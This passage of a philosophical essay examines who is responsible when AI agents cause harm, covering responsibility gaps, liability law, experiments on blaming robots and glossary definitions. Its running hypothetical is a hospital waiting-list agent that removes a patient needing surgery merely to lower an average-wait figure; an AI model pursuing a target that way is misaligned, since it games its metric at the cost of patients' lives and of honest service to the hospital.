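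This also answers the common worry that gaps would encourage carelessness, since careless people would still be to blame. Königs is convincing here, and his point leaves far fewer cases in which a company could plausibly say that nobody was responsible. He is less convincing about respect for the dead. Sparrow had argued that killing enemies without anyone being responsible for it treats them like vermin. Königs replied that an army could show respect in other ways, such as with monuments, and that it matters more to avoid killing civilians. The second point is surely right, but Sparrow also thought that grieving relatives were entitled to know who was responsible and why the person died, and a monument would not tell them that.

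Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objected that a responsibility gap is by definition something to worry about, just as something that bothers nobody is not a calamity. That may be true of the word "gap", but Königs could replace it with "absence" and keep the rest of his argument.

Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices wrong somebody whatever we do, and handing them to a machine could spare a person the burden of making them. Deciding which of two desperately ill patients should have surgery first might be such a choice. But the waiting-list agent did not spare anyone a tragic choice, because it removed the patient only to improve a figure.

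### Floridi's responsibility without fault

Twelve years after his paper with Sanders, Floridi approached the problem from the side of those who suffer the harm. *Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) considers harms that result from many actions, none of them wrong in itself. Theories based on intention miss these harms. If Alice means to do one thing and Bob another, and the two together cause a third, it doesn't follow that they meant to cause the third. The waiting-list case is at least roughly like this, since asking for shorter waits, selling software that pursues targets and approving routine changes all seem harmless on their own.

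Floridi's solution borrows from the way people train neural networks. When a network gives a wrong answer, the training procedure passes the error backwards and adjusts the connections that produced it. Under his proposal, we identify a harmful outcome and the network of agents whose actions caused it, then treat every agent in that network as fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. The agents change what they do, and we repeat the process until the outcome is acceptable. An agent can escape responsibility by showing that it was not involved. Everyone should know the rule in advance, so that they have a reason to be careful and to watch one another.

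Floridi illustrated this with two decisions by the Dutch Supreme Court. Cyclists in the Netherlands could ride two abreast but not three. In 1948 the court ruled that when a third cyclist joined a pair, all three were responsible, because any of them could easily have corrected the situation. In a 1931 case, a fourth boat had moored alongside three others on a river where the limit was three. The court held only the fourth boat's owner responsible, because the other owners would have found it much harder to correct the situation. A clerk with ten changes to check is more like one of the cyclists, while a clerk with five minutes to check hundreds is more like the owner of one of the first three boats.

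Floridi admitted that his rule would sometimes be unfair and might make people too cautious. He hoped that advance warning would reduce the unfairness and that incentives would encourage people to take reasonable risks. A deeper difficulty is that he was unclear about what he meant by "responsibility". He wrote that the agents are open to praise and blame, but also that the purpose is to prevent harm, not to blame or punish. If the rule assigns blame, that blame falls on people who have done nothing wrong. If it only assigns tasks and costs, it may be a good policy, but it does not answer Matthias and Sparrow's question of who deserves blame.

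### Should we change the concept?

Himmelreich and Köhler (2022), in *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering*, argue that the dispute is partly about concepts, so studying the machines more closely would not settle it. If responsibility requires control, and nobody controls a machine that can act against their plans, there will be responsibility gaps. If supervising the machine or working alongside it is enough, there may be none. They recommend conceptual engineering, which means working out which version of a concept we ought to use, given what we need it for. They don't think we should simply find out how people ordinarily use the word, since the ordinary concept might not be the best one for dealing with AI.

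They list six things that people use the concept of responsibility to do:

- keep a moral record of what someone's conduct says about them
- determine who has to explain what happened
- teach and communicate moral expectations
- determine what people deserve
- give people incentives to behave well
- decide who should compensate the victim

Himmelreich and Köhler imagine that a neighbour's tree falls on your car in a storm. Somebody has to bear the cost, and a society might decide that the neighbour should, even though the neighbour did nothing wrong and has nothing to explain. A concept of responsibility designed for compensation can therefore apply to people who had no control over the harm, but one designed to track what people deserve probably requires control.

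Himmelreich and Köhler claimed only to have shown how philosophers should work on the problem, not to have solved it. Their list helps explain why Floridi and Sparrow reached such different conclusions. Floridi's version of responsibility suits incentives and perhaps compensation, whereas Sparrow was concerned with who deserves punishment.

A single revised concept might serve some of these purposes at the expense of others. If the hospital stopped requiring that people have control over a harm to be responsible for it, it would always find somebody responsible. But it might then discipline a clerk who had done everything anyone could reasonably ask, which would be unfair however responsibility is defined. It may be safer to have several concepts. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) moves in this direction by dividing the idea of a gap into two more precise ones,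 epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

### The nearest worker

In practice, people often do find someone to blame, but the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that they may blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame, even if they had little control, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it.

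In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She bore some of the blame, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of drivers, and found that its software did not allow for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci thought the legal process had relied on too narrow an idea of control.

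AI agents could put many more people in this position. In 2026, Cheong and colleagues discussed programmers who approve an agent's code in bulk. Their signature might make them responsible for decisions they had no realistic chance to examine. There is also an economic reason to give reviewers too little time, which Matthias noticed in discussing a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist. Having a specialist check every result would settle who was responsible, but if one were available, nobody would need the machine. Similarly, if the hospital's clerk examined every change properly, that would use up much of the time the software saves.

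### Guilty minds

Most serious crimes require a particular mental state, known as mens rea. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have partly adopted, recognises four. For a crime that involves causing a result, such as a death, they are roughly as follows:

- **Purpose:** causing the result is the person's conscious aim.
- **Knowledge:** the person is practically certain that their conduct will cause it.
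- **Recklessness:** the person consciously ignores a substantial and unjustifiable risk of causing it.
- **Negligence:** the person is unaware of such a risk but should have been aware of it.

For recklessness and negligence, the person must also have fallen far below the standard of conduct the law expects. Criminal negligence is therefore harder to prove than the ordinary carelessness for which a court can award damages.

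The list avoids much of the philosophical argument about intention. Anscombe's man at the pump poisons the household knowingly but not on purpose, and a court can say so without deciding what an intention is. Prosecutors could apply the same categories to a hospital manager. The manager might have been reckless if they saw a report that the agent was removing patients who needed surgery and left it running, or negligent if they never looked at the reports. The same death could therefore lead to different charges or to no charge.

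The boundary between knowledge and recklessness is less clear when many people are at risk. Suppose each removal adds 0.08 to a patient's chance of dying, and the manager knows that the agent has removed 100 patients. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one patient will die because of a removal is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. The manager doesn't know who will die, but can be practically certain that someone will. Read literally, the Code might count this as knowledge, but lawyers disagree about whether statistical certainty is enough, and a prosecutor would probably find recklessness easier to prove.

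### Risky agents without intentions

These categories are designed for people, which could leave a loophole. If the law penalises an act only when it is intentional, a company might avoid liability by having software do it. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, proposed a way to close the loophole in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They think current AI programs do not have intentions as people do, and that the people who matter are those who design, deploy and use the programs. They therefore argue that the law should treat the programs as agents that act on people's behalf, create risks and have no intentions.

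In practice, courts would apply objective standards, which concern outward conduct rather than anyone's state of mind. They could presume that an agent intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of what it does, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability, under which someone has to pay for a harm even if they were not at fault. Ayres and Balkin did not want anyone to owe a lower duty of care just because they had replaced a human worker with a program. If a human scheduler had carelessly taken the patient off the list, the hospital would normally have to pay, and on their view it should not be better off for having used software.

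A great advantage of this proposal is that it would still work if Ayres and Balkin were wrong about the software. A judge could ask whether the removal met a reasonable standard without choosing between Searle and Dennett. Setting that standard is harder. The software might be more careful than a typical scheduler in most ways and much worse in one, and a court would have to decide whether to compare it with a person or with other software. Presumed intentions may be a fair basis for deciding who pays damages, but it would be troubling to send a manager to prison for a purpose the law had merely attributed to a program.

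### California and the European Union

California has adopted one rule of this general kind. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither the vendor of the waiting-list agent nor the hospital could therefore defend itself in a Californian court by arguing that the agent had acted on its own.

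AB 316 does not create a new right to compensation, so the family would still have to prove negligence or rely on another existing rule. Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether others were at fault. The manufacturer in Matthias's lift example had two excuses, that the system had changed itself and that nobody could have predicted the result. AB 316 rules out the first when a defendant uses it to blame the machine, but a defendant can still argue the second.

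The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to bring their laws into line. An injured person must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning after it is sold. This is almost the reverse of Matthias's argument, because a manufacturer that sells a learning machine is responsible for how the learning affects the machine's safety.

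The directive also helps people who cannot work out what went wrong inside a complicated product. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume the defect or link unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Unpredictability can still matter, because manufacturers can generally avoid liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. A company cannot meet this test merely by showing that its own engineers did not know.

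In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to cover claims based on fault. In some circumstances, it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims that someone used AI carelessly therefore still depend mostly on each member state's law.

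### Who would pay for the patient's death?

The family could sue the hospital for negligence. They would have to show that the hospital failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by giving the agent a target without forbidding it to remove patients, or by relying on a single clerk. If the clerk was careless, the hospital would normally be liable as the clerk's employer. If the clerk did as well as anyone could in five minutes, the family could argue that the hospital was careless to rely on a check that could not work.

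The family would also have to show that the removal more likely than not caused the death. Suppose again that a patient has a 0.10 chance of dying after removal and a 0.02 chance if kept on the list. Of every 100 patients removed, about ten would die, and two of those would have died anyway. The chance that the removal caused a particular death is therefore (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.10, or 80%. But if patients kept on the list had a 0.06 chance of dying, the figure would be only 40%, and the family could lose unless they had other evidence, even though the hospital had been just as careless.

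In a strict liability claim against the vendor, the family would not have to prove carelessness. If the new directive applied, they would have to show that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that this had caused the death. The vendor might reply that its product had done exactly what the hospital asked. The family would have a good answer, because people are entitled to expect that software for managing surgical patients will not drop those who need surgery. The directive would be less useful against the hospital, since it is aimed mainly at manufacturers and other suppliers, not organisations that merely use the products.

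Neither payment would settle who deserved blame. Königs thinks that a person might have a moral duty to pay for damage without being blameworthy for it. Under strict liability, the vendor could owe the family a large sum even if all its engineers had been conscientious. Conversely, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a rich company may easily afford to pay for the harm it causes, so payment may give it little reason to behave better.

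The family may also want to know whether the manager had seen the reports and ignored them. A negligence trial would probably have to examine that. A strict liability claim against the vendor would be easier to win, partly because the family would not have to prove what anyone knew, but the court might then never ask the manager.

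## How do people apply these words to machines?

Anyone defining "intention" or "responsibility" has reason to check how other people use the words, because a definition that ignores ordinary use may describe something other than what people mean. If a vendor defined a responsible product as one that keeps a log, the waiting-list patient's family could accept the definition and still not know whom to blame. But a definition that copies ordinary use also copies its inconsistencies, and experiments have found some large ones.

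### The chairman and the environment

The best-known example comes from the American philosopher Joshua Knobe. For *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003), he gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In one, the chairman of a company hears that a new programme will raise profits but harm the environment. He answers that he cares only about the profits, and the programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other story is almost the same, except that the programme helps the environment. Of those who read the first story, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read the second said he had helped it intentionally.

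The chairman foresees the side effect in both stories and doesn't care about it in either, so a definition based only on what he foresaw and wanted has to treat the two alike. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition he intended neither effect, since he would have started the programme anyway. If everything people knowingly bring about counts as intentional, he brought about both effects intentionally. Neither rule matches the answers most people gave.

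Knobe found the same pattern when he asked 42 people about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When the lieutenant knew his order would send soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally, but when he knew it would take them out of danger, only 30% said he did so intentionally. According to *Norms and the Knobe effect* (2011), later studies found the effect in children as young as four and in other languages and cultures.

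Knobe thought blame might be the explanation. On a scale from 0 to 6, his participants gave the chairman and the lieutenant an average of 4.8 for blame when they did harm, but only 1.4 for praise when they helped. If blame affects whether people call something intentional, an inquiry can't simply decide how much blame someone deserves by asking people what that person did intentionally. Ordinary usage could still be consistent, if "intentionally" partly means knowingly ignoring a reason not to do something. But that would make it a moral word, and engineers who want to measure a program's intentions need a non-moral one.

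Asking a chatbot would not avoid the problem. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tested language models on similar stories and found that the asymmetry was weak before fine-tuning (the further training that adapts a model for use) and stronger after it.

### A robot that pollutes the water

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) tested whether people judge machines in the same way as human beings. Each of 513 Americans read one of 12 versions of a story about a farm manager called Jarvis, who used a new fertiliser that polluted the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not. Many people fell ill in the versions with a dry season, and nobody did in those with a rainy one.

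Whether Jarvis knew mattered most. People thought it was wrong to use the fertiliser knowingly, and about equally wrong whether the employee, the company or the robot did it. They also thought the robot had about as much knowledge as the others and about as little desire to pollute the water.

People generally blamed the robot somewhat less. Oddly, when it knew about the pollution, they blamed it less if others fell ill than if the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer suggested that once someone has been hurt, people look for a human being who can really take responsibility, but their experiment didn't test this explanation. The difference was also barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Chance alone would produce one at least as large in about one experiment in 21.

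In a follow-up with 347 participants, Kneer and Stuart varied how sophisticated the robot was (*Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, 2021). In every version, the robot knew of a 20% risk of polluting the groundwater and used the fertiliser anyway. The simplest robot had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". A more advanced one had all of these concepts and could work out what people were thinking. The most advanced also had something like emotions, having learned "distress" by associating it with things like a low battery.

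Kneer and Stuart counted people as calling the robot reckless if they agreed that it knew it was putting people's health at risk. Ratings for recklessness and blame were much lower for the simplest robot than for the other two, which scored about the same. Adding emotions therefore made no clear difference to blame. Véliz, who thinks a moral agent must be able to feel, could reply that a robot can associate a word with a low battery without feeling anything.

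People thought it was about equally wrong for each of the three robots to use the fertiliser. Kneer and Stuart found this curious, because it allows for a wrong action that nobody is to blame for. It is less surprising on Floridi and Sanders's view that a machine can be the source of an evil without being a proper target of blame.

Kneer and Stuart also concluded that people shift blame from a robot's owner to the robot as it becomes more sophisticated. The evidence for this is weak. The difference in the owner's blame narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055), and a simpler explanation is that putting a robot in charge of fertiliser is more careless if it doesn't know what pollution is.

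### Eight kinds of responsibility

Most such experiments measure only blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked about eight kinds of responsibility, using bail cases adapted from real records in Florida. In one study of 200 Americans, either an AI program or a human judge advised the court. In another study of 194, the program or the judge made the decision. Every participant read four cases with the program and four with the judge, and rated statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

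| Kind of responsibility | What the statement said about the human or program | Who received higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | It should make sure that the defendant's rights are protected | Human |
| Task | Protecting those rights is its job | Human |
| Authority | It is in charge of protecting them | Human |
| Power | It has the necessary skills | Human |
| Answerability | It should justify its advice or decision | Human advisers, slightly; no clear difference for decision-makers |
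| Cause | Its advice or decision led to the outcome | No clear difference |
| Blame or praise | It deserves blame, or praise, for the outcome | No clear difference for blame; human decision-makers received more praise |
| Liability | It should compensate those harmed | No clear difference |

People thus gave the human judges more of what Hart called role responsibility than they gave the programs, but about the same amount of blame. A single question about "responsibility" would have hidden this. Blame and liability received the lowest ratings of all, for humans and programs alike, so the similar blame ratings may mostly reflect a reluctance to blame anyone for a bail decision.

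Participants agreed most strongly that the human or program should justify what it did. In the program's case, they may have wanted its own reasons, or only for someone to explain how it worked. Giving its own reasons would be answerability in Shoemaker's sense, but a technical report from the manufacturer could explain how it worked.

### The general and the autonomous aircraft

Sparrow wrote that people typically balk at the idea of a morally responsible machine. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this claim with his example of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. They told 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany that a general had sent the aircraft to attack a factory. In one version of the story the pilot was a man, and in the other it was an AI system.

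People thought the bombing equally wrong in both versions, but held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one. The gap was 0.89 standard deviations overall, ranging from 0.62 in the United States to 1.22 in Germany. Even so, the AI pilot's average rating for moral responsibility was above the middle of the scale in both countries and close to the middle in Japan. These ratings are hard to reconcile with Sparrow's claim about what people typically think.

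Participants held the general more responsible for sending the AI pilot than for sending the human one. Kneer and Christen found that the average rating for the general and the pilot together was about the same in both versions, as if participants had shifted responsibility from the AI pilot to the general. This fits Danaher's prediction that people would keep looking for someone to blame even if nobody deserved it, a mismatch he called a retribution gap.

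Kneer and Christen warned that people might partly excuse commanders who use machines. Their results support this only in a limited sense, because participants held a general who sent an AI pilot less responsible than a human pilot, but more responsible than a general who sent a human pilot. People elsewhere might answer differently, since all three countries studied are rich, industrialised democracies.

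A newer experiment had a different result. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read a story about a human user and an AI system, and judged the AI to be more of a cause of the outcome and more blameworthy than the user. They also rated the AI as better able to foresee what would happen, at 67.9 on average against the user's 38.1. Perhaps people expect less foresight from someone using software than from a general at war, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

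The answers people can choose from may also affect how they assign blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) compares how mock jurors divide fault when they can assign a share to the AI and when they can't. The comparison is sensible because courts cannot collect damages from software. The paper also cites earlier research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

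### Do people mean it literally?

People may really treat machines as moral agents, or they may use words such as "knew" and "wanted" as shorthand, as drivers do when they say that a car doesn't want to start. Dennett's intentional stance explains why this way of talking is useful even to someone who thinks that cars have no desires.

Stuart and Kneer tried to separate these explanations by asking participants to rate four statements on a single screen: that Jarvis knew about the pollution, that he "knew" in quotation marks, that he had information about it, and that he was aware of it. They expected participants to prefer the more cautious wordings if they were speaking loosely about the robot. Stuart and Kneer found no sign that people chose their words differently for the robot than for the employee or the company, and concluded that people meant what they said.

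This conclusion is too strong. Someone could consistently agree with all four statements, and anyone who knows something also has information about it. Participants had also already read in the story that the robot knew. They could agree that it did without believing that real robots know anything, just as readers of "Snow White" can agree that the magic mirror knows who is fairest without believing that real mirrors do.

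The follow-up partly answers the second criticism. Participants read that even the simplest robot was aware of the risk of pollution, but they generally did not accept that it knew it was endangering people's health, so they were doing more than repeating the story. However, people who use "knew" as shorthand for "had information" would probably answer the same way, since a robot with no concept of health has no information about it.

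An earlier experiment used a better method, letting people choose a less mental word instead. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery had found that most people said a simple robot called Jimmy saw red but denied that it felt pain. Fiala, Arico and Nichols (2014), in *You, Robot*, suspected that people said "saw" because they had no other way to report that Jimmy had processed the colour. They offered a list that also included "detected", "located" and "identified", and let people choose as many as they liked. Only 28% said that Jimmy saw green, while 57% said so of Timmy, a human student who did the same task.

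The figure for Timmy is suspiciously low, because a person with normal eyesight who picks out a green box has surely seen it. Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, argued that the list was discouraging people from choosing "saw". In a near-repeat with more participants, 42% chose it for Jimmy. Sytsma then changed "saw blue" to "saw the blue box", moved it to the top of the list and removed "detected". After all three changes, a clear majority said that Jimmy saw the box. Such small changes turned a minority into a majority, so we should be careful with the other figures in this section too. People may also speak more or less literally about intentions than about sight.

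*Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic* (Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked 66 people in Sweden directly whether today's robots have thoughts and intentions. Three (4.5%) said yes, 71.2% said robots have no genuine thoughts or intentions, and 24.2% didn't know. Asked whether robots could have them in principle, 18.2% said yes and 51.5% said no. This is good evidence against the idea that most people literally believe existing robots have minds. It is weaker evidence about Jarvis, because a story about a robot that makes its own decisions may lead people to imagine a far more advanced machine.

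The best test would ask the same people to interpret a machine's behaviour and then to say whether it has a mind. Jaime Banks came close to this in a study that Stuart and Kneer describe. Her participants attributed mental states to a robot as readily as to a human who behaved the same way, yet about 60% said no when asked whether the robot had a mind. Many of them were apparently using mental terms as shorthand, but a large minority may have meant them literally.

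In *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, Datteri (2025) questioned whether people can attribute a mental state to a robot without believing the state is real. If they cannot, people who use mental terms only as shorthand are not attributing mental states. This is a reasonable way to use "attribute", but it makes the ratings harder to interpret, since they record what people say, which may not be what they believe.

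Shorthand is also a weaker explanation for "deserves blame" than for "knew". When Kneer and Christen asked separately about causal and moral responsibility, the average answers differed, so at least some people seem to be judging the machine in moral terms, not just saying that it was the part that went wrong. Others refuse to judge machines this way. Stuart and Kneer mention experiments by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which roughly 60 to 70% of participants were comfortable blaming artificial agents, but a large minority were not. An average near the middle of a scale could come from a group divided in this way, even if hardly anyone thought the machine was half to blame.

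### Could most people be wrong?

Stuart and Kneer acknowledged that people's willingness to blame machines doesn't settle whether machines deserve it. The participants were also judging short stories, mostly online, rather than events in which they had lost a relative. Many of the experiments took place before chatbots were common, so people might answer differently now.

How much people's answers matter depends partly on one's theory of responsibility. Himma could dismiss them as mistakes about consciousness. Shoemaker would find them more relevant, since he explains blameworthiness in terms of properly working anger. But an experiment can show only that people are angry, not that their anger is working properly. People blamed the robot less after a dry season, which gives some reason to doubt that it was, since it is hard to see how worse consequences could make the robot deserve less blame.

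Popular opinion can have effects even when it is wrong. If jurors believed that the waiting-list agent knew what it was doing, they might be more lenient towards the manager who left it running. The hospital's lawyer would therefore have reason to say that the software "decided" to remove the patient, and the family's lawyer would have reason to say that it "followed the target the hospital had set", although both descriptions are consistent with the log.

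## Why can a survey not define the words in a sentence each, and what can it do instead?

A writer can easily define one sense of "accountability", "responsibility" or "intentionality" in a sentence, and Hart's four senses of "responsible" take about a sentence each. Tolmeijer and colleagues had trouble because a single sentence would have had to cover every sense of a word, and choosing one sense would have seemed to take sides in a dispute about the others.

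### How Tolmeijer and colleagues avoided the words

The team wanted to describe attempts to build ethical machines, not to introduce readers to moral philosophy. They searched eight databases, followed up related work and selected 49 papers, which describe 48 machines. They then sorted the machines by ethical theory, technology and design choices that were not purely technical.

The survey's short section on terminology presents several rival definitions, including Himma's definition of an agent, which requires mental states, and Floridi and Sanders's definition of accountability, which does not. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen instead rate machines on two scales, one for autonomy and one for sensitivity to moral considerations. An email filter is not an agent under Himma's definition but can be accountable under Floridi and Sanders's. Wallach and Allen would presumably give it a low score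 for moral sensitivity. A single definition that fit all of these views would have almost no content.

The team did explain three words in passing, when they reported that Sullins requires a robotic moral agent to have autonomy, intentionality and responsibility. Drawing on *The Oxford Dictionary of Philosophy*, they explained autonomy as "the capacity for self-government", intentionality as the "aboutness" of many or all conscious states, and responsibility as "those things for which people are accountable".

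These explanations do not match what Sullins wrote. He used autonomy to mean only freedom from direct control, and he doubted that even humans have a more radical kind. He used intentionality to mean an apparent "intention" to do good or harm. The quotation marks are his and also appear in the abstract of his 2006 article. A map of Paris is about something but does not seem to intend anything, so the dictionary's phrase would not help anyone apply his test. He used responsibility to mean a duty. The dictionary's phrase could include duties, but it mentions only people, and Sullins was writing about robots.

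The mismatch matters because the team also said that Sullins's requirements partly overlap with Himma's. Himma thinks moral agents must be conscious, while Sullins thinks they need not be. Explaining Sullins's "intentionality" in terms of conscious states makes their views look more alike than they are, so this short definition was probably worse than none.

For the machines themselves, the team avoided the popular phrase "autonomous moral agent" because they thought "agent" was open to dispute and "autonomous" meant different things in different papers. They instead wrote "ethical machine", meaning a machine in which someone has implemented an ethical theory, implicitly or explicitly. This avoids the argument about agency but has other problems. "Ethical" is usually a compliment, yet a machine that applies a bad theory, or applies a good one badly, would count as an ethical machine. The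 word "implicitly" also makes it debatable whether the waiting-list agent counts, since someone could describe cutting the average wait as a crude theory about good consequences.

The team's rules for choosing papers were much clearer. They accepted only systems that were explicitly sensitive to ethical variables, and only papers whose main subject was ethical behaviour. The waiting-list agent meets neither condition. A survey can therefore use a loose definition if it has strict rules about what to include.

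The survey team also left degrees of agency and autonomy out of its classification, because the papers rarely discussed them and adding them would have made the scheme confusing. The team did make hard judgements elsewhere. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified every machine's ethical theory over several rounds, and labelled four papers "ambiguous" when they could not agree. The team then sent a draft to 45 of the researchers whose systems it had classified, and changed six features across four papers after 18 replied. It could not have checked agency ratings against the papers in the same way, because the papers hardly mentioned agency.

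The decision is harder to defend for responsibility. A page earlier, the team had cited the attribution of responsibility as an example of a fundamental problem that makes machine ethics necessary. Readers could reasonably ask which kind of responsibility the team meant, and one sentence could have answered that.

### A glossary with five columns

Jordan, Day and Ingram (2017), in *A Glossary for Discussion of Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, took the opposite approach and collected as many definitions as they could. They were working for an initiative of IEEE, a large professional association of engineers, which wanted its committees to use words consistently. The glossary has room for five definitions of each term, one from ordinary language and four from groups of disciplines. In shortened form, two of its entries are:

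| Field | Accountability | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | Having to answer for one's conduct; blameworthiness; owing a satisfactory answer to an outside overseer | Being able to fulfil a duty; being reliable; being accountable for actions; liability |
| Computing | Accepting responsibility for personal or confidential data, and putting failures right | No definition, only "We welcome recommendations!" |
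| Engineering | A professional rule that engineers should behave honourably, responsibly, ethically and lawfully | The same rule, with specific duties such as signing documents |
| Government and social science | How public agencies manage people's expectations; officials' duty to answer for what they do | A government that responds to public opinion, has prudent policies and is accountable to elected representatives |
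| Philosophy | One part of being responsible: being open to sanctions for flouting the demands of a relationship | Deserving a reaction such as praise or blame |

Suppose a programmer looks up "accountability" in the computing column and learns that it involves accepting responsibility. That column doesn't define responsibility, so the programmer turns to ordinary language. One meaning there is being accountable for one's actions, which leads back to the original word.

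There are two ways to avoid this circularity, and they give different definitions. The ordinary meaning of accountability includes answering to an outside overseer, which is close to Bovens's forum. The philosophical meaning of responsibility refers to praise and blame, which people can deserve even if no overseer exists. A programmer who only wanted a definition would have to choose between them.

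The empty cell is surprising, because Chockler and Halpern had published a formula for degrees of responsibility in 2004. The selection method may explain the gap. Jordan and colleagues searched journals for definitions and preferred the most cited or "most capacious" (broadest) ones, and a formula for one narrow measure is unlikely to be the broadest definition. The engineering cells have a different problem, since telling engineers to behave responsibly does not explain what responsibility is.

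The same system can also fit a term's definition in one column but not in another. The glossary's ordinary-language definition of an agent is an intelligent being who acts by will and from intention, while one of its computing definitions is "autonomous decision-making entities". The hospital's software clearly fits the computing definition, but few people would say that it acts by will.

Jordan and colleagues called these definitions a "repository of possibilities" for people writing standards, and did not present any of them as final. The glossary serves that purpose fairly well. It is less useful for making language consistent, because two committees could both follow it and still mean different things by the same word.

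Later IEEE documents have not removed the difficulty. In 2019 IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* made accountability one of eight principles, under which people should create and operate systems "to provide an unambiguous rationale for all decisions made". The waiting-list agent comes close to satisfying this, since its log includes the calculation that removing the patient would lower the average, but that is a terrible reason to remove a patient.

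IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Accountability* (2022) defines ethical accountability as a set of values "pertaining to accountability" and a framework of expectations about taking responsibility. The definition uses the word it is defining, and again relies on responsibility. The group that wrote it had held 16 workshops, so haste probably doesn't explain the circularity. The group also wanted responsibility to stay with humans and organisations because it thought assigning any to the systems themselves was premature.

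The document does better on what an organisation must do. Among other things, it calls for early warnings when a learning system may be going wrong and a plan for emergencies. An inspector could check for both without a good definition of accountability.

### Why the definitions go wrong

Some of these problems come from ambiguity, which is the easiest cause to deal with. "Intentionality" can mean either "aboutness" or "intention", so a writer who uses those two plainer words avoids the confusion that affected Sullins's test.

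Some definitions assume a disputed theory. Himma's definition of an agent, for example, settles his disagreement with Floridi and Sanders in advance. A writer can avoid this by leaving the disputed part open, as Rudy-Hiller did in his core definition of moral responsibility. But readers then can't use the definition to decide the hard cases, which are often why they looked the word up.

Circular definitions are harmless when readers already understand one of the two words, but they don't help a reader who wants to know whether the words differ. Bovens avoided circularity by defining accountability in terms of what actors and forums do, and Vincent did so by tracing outcome responsibility back to causes and duties.

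People also use the words for different purposes. A security engineer wants to know which login changed a file, a court wants to know who should pay, and a bereaved family may want to know whom to blame. IEEE volunteers wrote in a draft chapter on research methods that technologists often struggle with the imprecision and ambiguity of ethical language. Some of this apparent imprecision comes from the different purposes. A definition that suits the engineer may be useless to the family without being mistaken. Further research would not remove this difference, because the engineer and the family are asking different questions and do not disagree.

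### Gallie's champions

Some people also disagree about what the word means even though they use it for the same purpose and understand one another. Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that for some concepts such disputes can be reasonable and yet never end.

He imagined a sport something like skittles, in which nobody keeps score and the champions are whichever team plays best. One team specialises in speed, another in direction, and others in height or spin. Each team's supporters insist that their side are the true champions. All the teams learned the game by imitating the same admired team from the past, but they value different things in how it played. No general rule can settle which team is best, but the supporters are still having a real argument, because they are all judging who has done most to carry on the same way of playing.

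Gallie called such concepts essentially contested and set out seven conditions for them. The concept must express approval of some achievement. The achievement must have several parts that people can rank differently, and its form must be able to change unpredictably with circumstances. People who use the concept must know that others dispute their use of it, and they must accept the authority of an original example, like the admired team. Finally, it must be plausible that their rivalry helps to preserve or develop what was good in the example. Gallie's real cases were democracy, art, social justice and religious traditions such as Christianity.

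The last two conditions separate a contested concept from a confused one, where a single word covers ideas that people should have kept apart. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, treats the shared example as central to the theory, although other interpreters give it less weight. Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, applies the theory to words such as "professionalism" in medical education, and likewise stresses that not every disputed concept qualifies.

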